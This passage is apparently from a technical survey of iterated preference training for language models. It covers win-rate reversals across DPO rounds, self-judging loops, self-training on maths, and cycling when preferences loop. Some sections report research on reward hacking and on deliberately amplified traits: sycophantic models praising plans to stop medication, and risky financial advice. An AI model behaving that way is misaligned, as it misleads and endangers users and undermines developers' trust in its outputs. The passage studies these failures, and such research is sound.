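| Policy marks itself, Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Policy marks itself, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

Both DICE runs lost nearly seven points in round three, which was most of what they had gained. The standard error on 805 questions is about 1.5 points at these win rates, so the drops are too large to be noise in the test questions. Training noise is harder to rule out because the table has only one run per row, but three of the four rows show a clear fall at the same point.

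The starting models had already done one round of DPO, so DICE's third round is their fourth. Liu and colleagues stopped after three rounds in total, so their rising scores don't conflict with DICE's. Chen and colleagues note that two earlier methods, including the self-judging one described below, also improved for only three rounds.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, found a reversal one round earlier. In round one they trained Llama 3.2 3B on human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's public data. In later rounds the policy wrote new answers and UltraRM-13B ranked them. They deliberately reversed 10% of the labels before each round. The plain loop's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three.

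Their other measures also rose in round two and fell in round three, by different amounts. On prompts like the training ones, the win rate against the SFT policy's answers was 56.8% in round one, 61.5% in round two and 59.7% in round three. On UltraFeedback prompts, which the policy had not trained on, it was 54.2%, 57.4% and 51.1%, so by round three nearly all the gain over the SFT policy had gone.

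### What could cause the reversal

Excessive length explains these drops poorly. A policy that writes overlong responses should keep its raw win rate and lose only the length-controlled one, as partly happened in the plain loop of Liu and colleagues. DICE's raw win rate also fell in round three, from 20.2% to 15.3% for Zephyr and from 31.0% to 26.2% for Llama 3, and DICE had balanced the lengths of its pairs.

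Fu and Xue's result is even harder to attribute to the judge's errors. UltraRM-13B both ranked the pairs and scored the finished policies, and the policy's score fell from 0.621 to 0.589, close to the SFT policy's 0.582. If the policy had been exploiting UltraRM-13B's errors, that score should have kept rising while outside measures fell. The drop suggests a failure of learning instead.

Label noise seems to matter a great deal. Fu and Xue repeated the plain loop with different shares of reversed labels and measured win rates against the SFT policy:

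| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels, the policy kept improving for three rounds, though its gains shrank. The last row is weak evidence about accumulating errors, because most of its labels mark the worse answer as better and so train the policy to give worse answers. The 10% and 30% rows are more informative, but their round-three falls are only about two points each, so repeated runs would help confirm them.

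Fu and Xue blame the moving reference policy. When a policy that has learned from wrong labels becomes the next round's reference, the constraint keeps the next policy close to those mistakes. The previous section described another possible problem with resetting the reference every round. If the reward doesn't change, this is equivalent in theory to a single run with a penalty that weakens each round. Fu and Xue instead build the reference from a weighted average of all the policies so far, with weights learned from the preference data. With this reference, the win rate against the SFT policy reached 68.4% in round three, compared with 63.7% for a simple average.

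That is reasonable evidence that a steadier reference helps, and it also helped with clean labels (70.8% against 63.9%). But the plain loop improved with clean labels despite having the same moving reference, so a moving reference alone does not produce the reversal. Chen and colleagues also compared original and updated references directly, on old pairs. In the second round, Zephyr scored 5.0% with its original reference and 4.6% with an updated one, and Llama 3 scored 21.0% and 22.5%. Moving the reference made almost no difference there, although it had moved by only one round.

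Dong and colleagues kept the SFT policy as the reference in all three rounds, continued training from the latest policy, and pooled the pairs from every round. Their final model reached 31.3%, against 22.5% for DPO on a fixed dataset. They publish no scores by round, which limits comparison with Fu and Xue's loop. Their procedure also returns whichever round's policy does best on a validation set, so a reversal would not show in the final result. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), iterated DPO amplified a trait when each round continued from the previous round's model, but not when each round restarted from the first model. The reference changed along with the starting point, so either could explain the difference.

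Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that prompts become less useful for training when they are reused, but this is a guess they did not test. Fu and Xue also reused their prompts and saw no reversal with clean labels, which is mild evidence against it. Dong and colleagues used 20,000 new prompts in each round, as did Shen and colleagues by default, so the idea would be easy to check.

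DICE's judges may have drifted from the original preference data over successive rounds. The first judge reflected what the model had learned from UltraFeedback, but each later judge reflected what the model had learned in the previous round, mostly from the previous judge's rankings. To limit this, Chen and colleagues mixed the original pairs back in, making up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3. The first judge did fairly well, agreeing with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preferences. They did not repeat the test in later rounds, where any drift would be more likely to appear.

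These explanations can also work together. If the policy's answers become more alike each round, even a fixed judge will make more mistakes in ranking them. Label noise, which Fu and Xue held constant, would then rise each round, and a moving reference would carry the mistakes forward.

### Judges that change

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the self-judging method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a frozen reward model limits the loop because it cannot improve along with the policy. They had one model, Llama 2 70B, both answer the prompts and score the answers, then trained it with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. They ran three rounds and reported that the model got better at following instructions and at judging.

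If judging does improve, this loop has an advantage over one with a fixed judge. The pairs contain no information from outside the model, though, so the improvement plausibly comes from knowledge that the model already had but applied inconsistently, which training on answers could bring out. In that case the gains should run out. Yuan and colleagues stopped at three rounds, so their run doesn't show whether a fourth would have brought a fall like DICE's.

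Chen and colleagues' self-marking loop did worse, but it was an imperfect copy of Yuan and colleagues' loop, whose model was given examples of good judging before the loop began. Chen and colleagues only prompted theirs. The 0-to-5 scale is also coarse. With 16 answers and six possible marks, at least three answers must share a mark, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this matters more once the answers are good. In Shen and colleagues' one-round test, a policy trained on its own marks reached 21.0%, about the same as one trained on a larger model's marks (20.5%), while one trained on PairRM's rankings reached 23.9%.

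Self-judging can also look successful while the policy converges on wrong answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the judge scores each answer by its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. If each round reaches its optimum with a penalty coefficient of 1, the new probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1. An answer that starts at 60%, against 40% for its only rival, rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. The loop therefore converges on whatever the policy already favoured. This improves the policy if the favoured answers are usually right, and otherwise makes it confidently wrong.

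Later work trained the judge too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding was motivated by the concern that a judge that stops improving saturates the feedback and invites reward hacking. The model also judges its own judgements, and DPO trains it on those as well. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Meta-Rewarding reached a length-controlled win rate of 39.4% on Llama 3 8B, against 34.9% for self-rewarding. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the better judge delayed a reversal or only raised the score in every round.

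*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is closer to the loops in the earlier sections because it keeps a separate reward model. It adapts that model to the responses of each new policy and reports gains over three to four rounds. This addresses the same problem as a refresh but doesn't require a new batch of human labels.

### What carries over to human-labelled loops

Length growth is probably worst when the judge is fixed. In Liu and colleagues' paper, one of the plain loop's answers explains at length why the moon is visible by day, with a numbered list of reasons, some of them wrong. People who read such answers every week would presumably start choosing shorter ones, and a refreshed reward model would learn from their choices. Llama 2-Chat's answers did get longer, but the growth had slowed by the end, and CharacterFlywheel's answers got shorter.

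The results about the policy's side of the loop should carry over better to loops with human labels. When one policy writes both answers, the pairs become increasingly alike, and Llama 2's annotators reported more and more near ties. Human labels are also noisy, so Fu and Xue's clean-label condition, the only one that improved in all three rounds, is the least realistic. Their condition with 30% of labels randomly reversed may be too pessimistic, because human disagreement is concentrated in close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm. Meta ran six rounds of DPO on human labels for Llama 3 but did not publish scores by round, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

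The plain baselines also need some caution, because the people who ran most of them were proposing a replacement. Fu and Xue's method has a setting that controls how evenly it weights past policies. They tried six values and kept the one with the highest win rate, 68.4%, which is the same kind of measure they report as their result. The other values gave 63.0% to 67.1%, still above the plain loop's 59.7%, but the plain loop got no comparable search. Chen and colleagues chose how much old data to mix in by the best score over the first two rounds, then kept that share for the third, which inflates the round-two score and may exaggerate the fall after it. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning β in every round for the plain loop as well, and theirs did best of the plain loops.

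## Repeated self-training measured by correct answers and by traits

The judges in the previous section could be wrong, so it was hard to tell why scores fell in the third round. Mathematics problems largely avoid this difficulty because a program can compare the policy's final answer with the known one. This check stays the same between rounds and does not reward length, though it also passes solutions that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning. In the loops below, the policy writes many solutions to each problem, and the next round trains on them after they are marked.

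### Accuracy round by round

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for four rounds. In each round, the policy wrote 30 solutions per problem for about 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K, and the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones for DPO. Each round started from the previous policy and also used it as the reference. Like Shen and colleagues, the team added a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answers probable. Without this term, the first round reached 61.8% accuracy instead of 73.1%.

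Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, trained models without known correct answers. They first marked solutions against GPT-4o's answers, and in later rounds they treated the policy's own most common answer to each problem as correct. They tested every round on problems with known answers, so their accuracy figures don't depend on these assumed answers. Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, trained on the same 300,000 problems each round, while Llama 3.1 8B received about 160,000 new ones.

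The table starts Jiao and colleagues' models after the GPT-4o stage. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems.

| Round | Llama 2-Chat 70B: GSM8K, same problems each round | Mathstral 7B: MATH, same problems each round | Llama 3.1 8B: MATH, new problems each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.6% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 67.8% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 68.6% | 56.6% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 68.2% | 57.0% |
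| 4 | 81.6% | | 57.4% |
| 5 | | | 57.8% |

Llama 2-Chat's accuracy rose by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points over four rounds. The last gain is smaller than the standard error, about 1.2 points on roughly 1,000 test problems, so accuracy had nearly stopped rising. Pang and colleagues also tried one round with twice as many pairs, which reached 74.8%, against 78.0% for two ordinary rounds. This is fairly good evidence that solutions from an updated policy improve accuracy more than extra solutions from the old one.

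Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain both the early gains and the levelling off with a theoretical model of training on verified answers. A better policy gets more of its answers accepted, which gives the next round more data. This sustains improvement for a while, but the effect presumably weakens as the acceptance rate approaches 100%.

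### Running out of useful problems

Jiao and colleagues suggest two reasons why their loop levels off, one being that the policy's guesses at the correct answers stop improving. They checked this in a parallel experiment on programming, where the policy's most common output served as the expected result of each test. A known correct program passed 62.7% of these tests in the initial round and 66.8% in each of the next two. It passed 82.4% of tests built from GPT-4o's solutions.

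The other reason is a shortage of problems at the right difficulty. A problem yields a training pair only if the policy gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. With 10 attempts and a success rate p, the chance of this is

1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

At p = 50%, a problem almost always yields a pair (99.8%). At p = 98% or p = 2%, it does so only 18% of the time. As the policy improves, easy problems mostly drop out of the training data, and the hardest ones rarely enter it.

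The shortage of problems is the better general explanation, because Pang and colleagues' loop also levelled off even though they had an exact answer key. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping the policy would still make enough mistakes to learn from.

Loops that train only on correct answers overrepresent easy questions, which supply more correct answers than hard ones. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) tracked the training data of models that answer questions about images. Over five rounds, questions the model always answered correctly took up a growing share, displacing those it answered correctly a quarter of the time. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports that scores on medical exam questions rose and then declined over five rounds with two standard methods of this kind. A version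 that collected more of the hard examples kept improving, though by less each round.

In the table, Llama 3.1, trained on new problems, improved in all five rounds. Each gain was within the noise, but five rises in a row are unlikely to be chance. The new problems may have prevented the levelling off, but Llama 3.1 was also a weaker model with more room to improve, and its gains shrank from 0.9 points to 0.4. Jiao and colleagues could not run the obvious comparison on Mathstral because it did not improve when they trained it on Llama's problems, probably because it had already seen them in earlier training. Training Llama five times on one set of 160,000 problems would have been a fairer control.

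New problems need to differ from the old ones in substance. *R-Diverse* (2026) studies self-play, in which the loop generates its own problems. The existing method R-Zero reached an average maths score of 49.1 in round three, then fell to 42.9 by round five. A variant that penalised problems that resembled earlier ones or needed the same skills improved throughout and ended at 52.6.

### Gains the first policy could already reach

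Accuracy on one attempt per problem doesn't show whether a policy has learned to solve harder problems or has become more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested this with three training loops. Each began with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the last policy wrote 50 answers to every training problem and was then trained further. Iterated SFT trained on the correct answers, iterated DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the third method alternated the two.

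They ran all three on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, the MBPP programming problems and CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. The table gives Mistral's best accuracy in any round.

| Task | SFT policy | Iterated SFT | Iterated DPO | Alternating SFT and DPO |
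|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Wu and colleagues chose the best round by its test score, which slightly overstates the performance of the later policies. The largest MBPP gain is 9 problems out of 500 and could easily be noise, but the gains on GSM8K and CSQA are clearly real.

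The best method depended mostly on how often the SFT policy was right. Iterated DPO or the alternating method did best when more than half of the policy's sampled answers to the test problems were correct, and iterated SFT did best below half, except for Mistral on MATH. This rule fits 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but Wu and colleagues derived it from those same combinations and call it preliminary.

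Wu and colleagues then collected the test problems that a later Mistral policy solved and the SFT policy had failed, and gave the SFT policy up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the loop hardly taught the policy to solve new problems and mainly made it better at choosing the right answer from those it could already produce.

Their example is a question about how many grams of crisps someone can eat with 200 calories left, when a 300-gram bag holds 1,250 calories. In the first two rounds, the policy's most likely answer was 1,050 grams, but some samples gave the correct answer, 48 grams. A later policy gave 48 grams as its most likely answer, using steps that had appeared in those samples.

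The test is easier to pass than it looks. Random guessing among CSQA's five options would produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 97% of the time, so success on that task is almost no evidence of ability. On the other tasks, a policy that solves a problem on one attempt in 20 would still succeed within 64 attempts 96% of the time. Going from that rate to solving the problem on the first attempt is a large improvement for anyone using the model. Wu and colleagues also did not give the SFT policy 64 attempts at the problems that the later policies still failed. If it had solved most of those too, the test would only show that 64 attempts are enough for most problems.

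In Pang and colleagues' experiment, repeated training did more than make the policy settle on its most common answers. Before training, taking the most common of 32 answers from Llama 2-Chat gave 70.7% accuracy, which is roughly what a policy would reach if it only learned to give its most common answer every time. After one round, a single answer was right 73.1% of the time, and after four rounds, 81.6%. By training with the answer key, the policy had learned to prefer correct answers that were in the minority, and this carried over to problems outside the training set.

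### Fewer ways of reaching an answer

Wu and colleagues also measured the diversity of Mistral's 50 answers to each problem. They counted distinct word sequences, compared the answers' meanings with a sentence-embedding model, and, for mathematics, counted distinct equations. Diversity fell steadily on all three measures under all three training methods, for both correct and incorrect answers. Answers stayed slightly more varied in meaning under iterated DPO than under iterated SFT. Wu and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them.

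Wu and colleagues do not test why correct answers also lose variety, but their sampling procedure probably contributes. They sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.75 before rescaling. Suppose a policy uses one valid opening in 80% of its solutions and another in 20%, and each round trains it to match its own samples. The common opening's share then rises to 86%, 92% and 96% over three rounds, although both openings earn the same marks. Limited sampling has a similar effect. A method the policy uses in 1% of its answers will be missing from a set of 50 answers about 61% of the time.

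A narrower range of answers is a problem when the most common answer is wrong. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that after self-training, the policy was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but slightly less likely to solve it within many. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes the same narrowing when a model learns from its own outputs without an answer key, which can lock in a wrong answer, as in the self-judging loops of the previous section. Jiao and colleagues' later rounds faced the same risk because the policy marked its own work.

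To measure transfer, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which have five difficulty levels. Accuracy on the MATH problems fell over the rounds with iterated SFT and with the alternating method, and rose with iterated DPO. Wu and colleagues argue that even the DPO gain favored easier problems over harder ones, because the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest.

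A rise in that ratio doesn't show that the policy got worse at hard problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the ratio would still rise from 75% to 80%. The transfer results, like the diversity scores, appear only as curves, so readers cannot look up the accuracy on the hardest level.

Model size may also matter. Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating method for five rounds on Llama 2 70B. Accuracy on GSM8K again peaked and then declined after the fourth round, and diversity again fell, but transfer to MATH improved. They suspect that larger models generalise better over repeated rounds. However, the 70B run also updated only a small set of added weights, which limits how far the policy can move and might also have helped preserve transfer.

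Results on hard problems are also more encouraging in Jiao and colleagues' study. They selected 1,580 MATH problems that Mathstral got wrong after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even when it took the most common of 16 answers. Accuracy on these problems rose from 19.6% to 23.6% after training on GPT-4o's answers, then to 24.6% and 26.7% over two rounds of self-marking. Selecting problems that the SFT policy had failed inflates the first rise, since later policies would get some of them right by luck, but it does not explain the rise from 23.6% to 26.7%.

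### Traits that fade and traits that run away

Repeated self-training could in principle push a personality trait a long way, because a trait, unlike accuracy, has no 100% ceiling and no right direction to move in. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* describes experiments in which researchers at the University of Chicago gave models a trait and then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. An idempotent operation changes nothing when repeated. The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (giving risky financial advice), superstitious optimism, a mystical "bliss" persona and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

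GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 everyday questions per trait, rating both the trait and coherence from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trait-carrying model's. GPT-4o-mini never chose any training data, so the models could not be trained to exploit its scoring errors.

In the supervised version, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples of the trait. They had it answer open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, then trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. They repeated this for several cycles, and in some runs for 20. Traits usually faded or stayed level. Superstitious optimism amplified with 24 starting examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. In a variant where models wrote documents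 instead of answering questions, traits amplified in 12 of 270 runs.

The researchers also reran selected supervised configurations with new random seeds. The trait amplified in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the original trait-carrying model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. It amplified in only 1 of 170 reruns that also recreated that model. This makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because the recreated model often failed to acquire the trait, leaving nothing to amplify.

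With DPO, by contrast, traits grew if each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but mostly did not if it restarted from the initial one. The preferred answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so training always favoured the newer behaviour. In the continued runs, superstitious optimism and bliss kept rising and sometimes reached an extreme, while misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely rose. In the restarted runs, the trait score rose only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, and it stopped rising after the second cycle.

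A simple model shows why the starting point matters so much. Let s be how far the trait stands above its level in the initial model, and suppose one cycle of DPO shifts a model by a fraction c of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Then

restarting: next s = c × s

continuing: next s = s + c × s

With s = 10 and c = 0.5, the trait over three rounds is 5, 2.5 and 1.25 with restarting, and 15, 22.5 and 33.8 with continuing. Restarting amplifies the trait only if c is above 1, while continuing amplifies it whenever c is above zero. Restarting also worked better in Wolf and colleagues' simulation with a gold reward model, although the failure there was a collapse in quality.

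Continuing from the last model is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. When the researchers did this with supervised training on documents, they found no significant amplification, and for hopelessness it made little difference to the results. Supervised training copies the previous model's level of a trait, usually imperfectly, whereas DPO pushes the model away from the rejected answers and has no level at which to stop.

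Another test took the rejected answers from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model, which is closer to how a developer would compare successive versions. Successive models differ much less, so growth should have slowed considerably if DPO's effect were proportional to the difference between the answers, as in the simple model. The trait still grew reliably. Small differences may have been enough because a preference pair records only which answer won, not by how much.

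### What amplification costs

In the supervised runs, amplification usually made the model unusable. The model with the highest score for superstitious optimism answered mostly with lucky emojis, and the hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry" or similar phrases. The researchers see this as a natural safeguard, since nobody would deploy such a model. The models amplified for sycophancy, however, stayed fluent while praising plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

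The DPO runs also lost less coherence. Their coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, but sentences shrank to short fragments by the fourth cycle. A measure of how many plausible next words the model has at each step rose along with the trait, so these models were not just repeating a stock phrase. This measure dropped sharply only in three runs with large datasets and a weak constraint on distance from the reference model, and coherence dropped in those runs too.

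These models were mostly small and trained on 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, and the researchers built every pair to favour the newer behaviour. Human labellers would probably start rejecting bliss long before it became extreme, though they might keep rewarding flattery, as users of GPT-4o did at first. The DPO result therefore shows what happens when the labels never penalise a growing trait.

### What a refreshed reward model would change

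Wu and colleagues checked answers against an answer key in their loops, so there were almost no errors for a refresh to correct. Accuracy still levelled off, while answers kept growing more alike. The same could plausibly happen in RLHF with a very accurate reward model, and a flat curve of gold reward or win rates would not show the loss of variety. Labellers would also see less varied answers at the next refresh, a problem Anthropic partly avoided by deploying several snapshots at once.

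Adding answers from the SFT policy to each batch would also help labellers correct a trait that the policy now shows in every answer. The Chicago experiments also paired old behaviour with new, but they amplified the trait because the new answer always won. If labellers were free to choose the old answer, such pairs could reduce the trait.

Developers could measure the loss of variety by giving every version the same prompts, sampling about 50 answers to each prompt, and counting how many differ substantially from one another.

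## Cycling when preferences form a loop

Most of the swings in the runs so far were single overshoots that someone corrected, as when Meta brought false refusals back down after V5 of its character model. In the first section's toy example, swings die out on their own when k is below 1. A sustained cycle needs something that keeps changing the policy even when the labels are accurate and nobody changes the rules. Preferences that form a loop could do this, because every response then loses to another.

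### Three styles and no best one

Suppose labellers compare brief (A), detailed (B) and chatty (C) answers, and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of comparisons. Such preferences are intransitive. They can arise even when every labeller is consistent. If a third of the labellers rank the styles A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this kind.

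If the first policy writes only A and each new policy is trained solely to beat the one before, the policies switch to C, then B, then back to A, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each policy beats its predecessor 70% of the time, so a developer who compared only successive policies would think they were steadily improving. Comparing the third policy with the first would reveal the problem, because B loses to A.

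An equal mixture of the three styles is stable. A wins 50% of comparisons against the mixture on average, because it ties with itself, beats B 70% of the time and beats C 30% of the time. B and C also average 50%. No policy can therefore beat the mixture, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for the labeller's preference.

A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent the loop. If its training data contain equal numbers of A–B, B–C and C–A comparisons, it gives all three styles the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons. A reward model that ranked the styles would predict the wrong winner for one of the three pairs and match at most 57% of the labels. A model that took both responses as input together could match 70%.

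The result changes when the comparisons are unbalanced. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model matches each response's average win rate against the policy that wrote the training pairs. Suppose the policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C wins 64% of its comparisons on average, A 50% and B 36%, so the reward model ranks C first and the next policy favours C. Labels on that policy's responses then rank B first. Retraining the reward model on only the latest batch would therefore move the policy around the loop, even with unlimited accurate labels.

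Pooling old data, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, would probably slow the cycle without ending it. In a rough model of pooling, known as fictitious play, each new policy is the style that does best against an equal mixture of all earlier policies. If the policy switches whenever another style ties with the current one, the sequence is A, C, C, B, B, B, A, A, A, C, C, C, and each style lasts three rounds from then on. The average of all the policies approaches an equal mixture of the three styles, but the latest policy never does. Pooling stopped the oscillation in the earlier toy example only because that example had a preferred value to settle on.

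A small change in who does the labelling could also produce a swing. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a loop. If one group makes up slightly less than a third of the population, the first response scores highest and the optimal policy produces only that response. If the group makes up slightly more than a third, the policy switches entirely to the second response. The equilibrium mixture hardly changes between the two cases. The pool of labellers changed during Anthropic's project and grew during Llama 2's, so such a flip could look like an oscillation of the training loop when the change in labellers caused it.

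### Circling the stable mixture

Real training changes a policy gradually instead of jumping to the best reply, but the policy can still cycle. Suppose it writes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. C wins 52% of comparisons against this policy, A wins 50% and B wins 48%. Training therefore makes C more common and B less common, and leaves A, the overused style, at about 40%. By the time A falls, C is overused, which favours B, so the policy circles the equal mixture instead of moving towards it.

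For some self-play methods, in which a policy trains against its own responses, the average over rounds reaches the equilibrium. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) cites a proof that an equal mixture of one such method's successive policies approximates the equilibrium. Developers could in principle release that mixture, but *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls this prohibitive because it would require storing and running every past model.

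A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can stop the cycling with less computation. It makes the latest policy converge, but to a point away from the equilibrium, much as the toy example with a penalty in the first section settled away from its preferred value. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) propose moving the reference policy only once training against it has stopped making progress. They prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy never increases from one move to the next, and that the policy converges to an equilibrium.

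The proof assumes that each stage comes close enough to its own optimum. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic setting, in which a model's parameters determine the policy. It proves that a simple self-play method also converges in this setting, but points to a possible stability problem.

### Cycles in a small game

Three other projects help show whether language models cycle in practice: Munos and colleagues' study, *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Like COMAL, all three replace the reward model's single score with a model that compares two responses directly.

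| Work | Language-model experiment | Evidence of cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Summarisation, final policy against averaged policy | Only predicted |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 42 iterations, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed in a three-response game; none reported in the language model |
| Wang and colleagues | Three rounds at 2 billion parameters, four at 8 billion | Predicted from theory; none reported in the language models |
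| Ye and colleagues | Three rounds, 7 billion parameters | Not tested |

In Liu and colleagues' game, response b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, while a beats c 80% of the time. At equilibrium, the policy produces a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterated DPO cycled between policies that each produced one response nearly every time. Two related methods also cycled, including iterated IPO (identity preference optimisation), a variant of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation), which adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, converged to the wrong mixture, while COMAL reached the equilibrium.

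The game results are good evidence that common training methods cycle when preferences loop strongly. But the policy in the game is three probabilities, the labels come from a known formula, and every iteration had ample samples. A language model chooses among an enormous number of responses, and some of them may be preferred to every response in the loop.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2-1.5B on prompts from UltraFeedback. In each iteration, the policy wrote five answers per prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter judge picked the best and worst. Iterated IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind after six iterations (one pass through the prompts), as its answers quickly grew longer. INPO's win rates began to fall after five passes, while COMAL's improved until the sixth. With the stronger penalty, INPO's win rate against the SFT policy fell from 77.0% at its best checkpoint to 70.4%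 at its last. These late declines resemble the reversals in the iterated DPO loops described earlier, and the declining methods did not return to their earlier peaks.

However, the test might have missed a cycle. Liu and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's average win rate against the best checkpoints of seven methods. In the three-style example, every policy wins exactly 50% against a balanced set of opponents, so a policy cycling through the styles would produce a flat line that looked like convergence. Comparing the checkpoints of one run directly with each other would have distinguished cycling from convergence.

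Munos and colleagues came closest to comparing a final policy with the average over training. One of their methods trains a policy against a moving average of its own past parameters. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared summaries from the final policy with summaries from the averaged policy. It preferred the averaged policy 48.0% of the time with a faster-moving average and 65.9% with a slower one.

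A decline in the final policy explains the 65.9% better than cycling does. The final policy won only 32.0% of comparisons with a standard RLHF policy, while its average won 51.0%. The three-style example of cycling predicts a tie, because the equal mixture wins 50% against every policy. The experiment also covers only one stretch of training, so it has no series of rounds in which a cycle could appear.

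Wang and colleagues demonstrate the theoretical problem in Kuhn poker, a simple card game, where the latest policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly. Their language models improved without any reported cycle. On one set of safety prompts, a fixed model's harmfulness score fell from 6.4 to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 over three rounds (lower is safer). Each change was about half the size of the one before, so the score seems to be settling. A policy trained on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent, a problem that updating the opponent reduces. They did not compare the final language model with an average over rounds.

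Ye and colleagues retrained their preference model on all past data in each round and restarted the policy from the SFT model. The final policy won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for a policy trained once on a fixed dataset. They publish no scores for individual rounds, so readers cannot tell whether the policy converged or cycled.

### How often real preferences loop

Evidence on natural loops is limited. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers a population divided among the six possible rankings of three responses. When the shares were drawn at random, about 6% of populations had looping preferences. Real people agree more than random shares would suggest, which should make loops among three given responses rarer. But 16 responses contain 560 trios, so loops have many more chances to occur.

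A loop also matters less if some other response beats every response in it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) includes datasets in which a fourth response beats three that form a loop. Training would give a policy that could write the fourth response no incentive to cycle among the other three.

These datasets do not show how common loops are, because the researchers deliberately built the loops into them. They took UltraFeedback responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then judged each pair on a different quality so that the results formed a loop. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built sets of 216 to 363 examples the same way. Both papers show that a suitable model can learn looping preferences if the data contain them.

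*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes similar loops when researchers combine many choices by one language model. It proposes that the model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself, much like those of the three groups of labellers above. If so, iterated RLHF with a single AI judge could face intransitive preferences without any disagreement between people.

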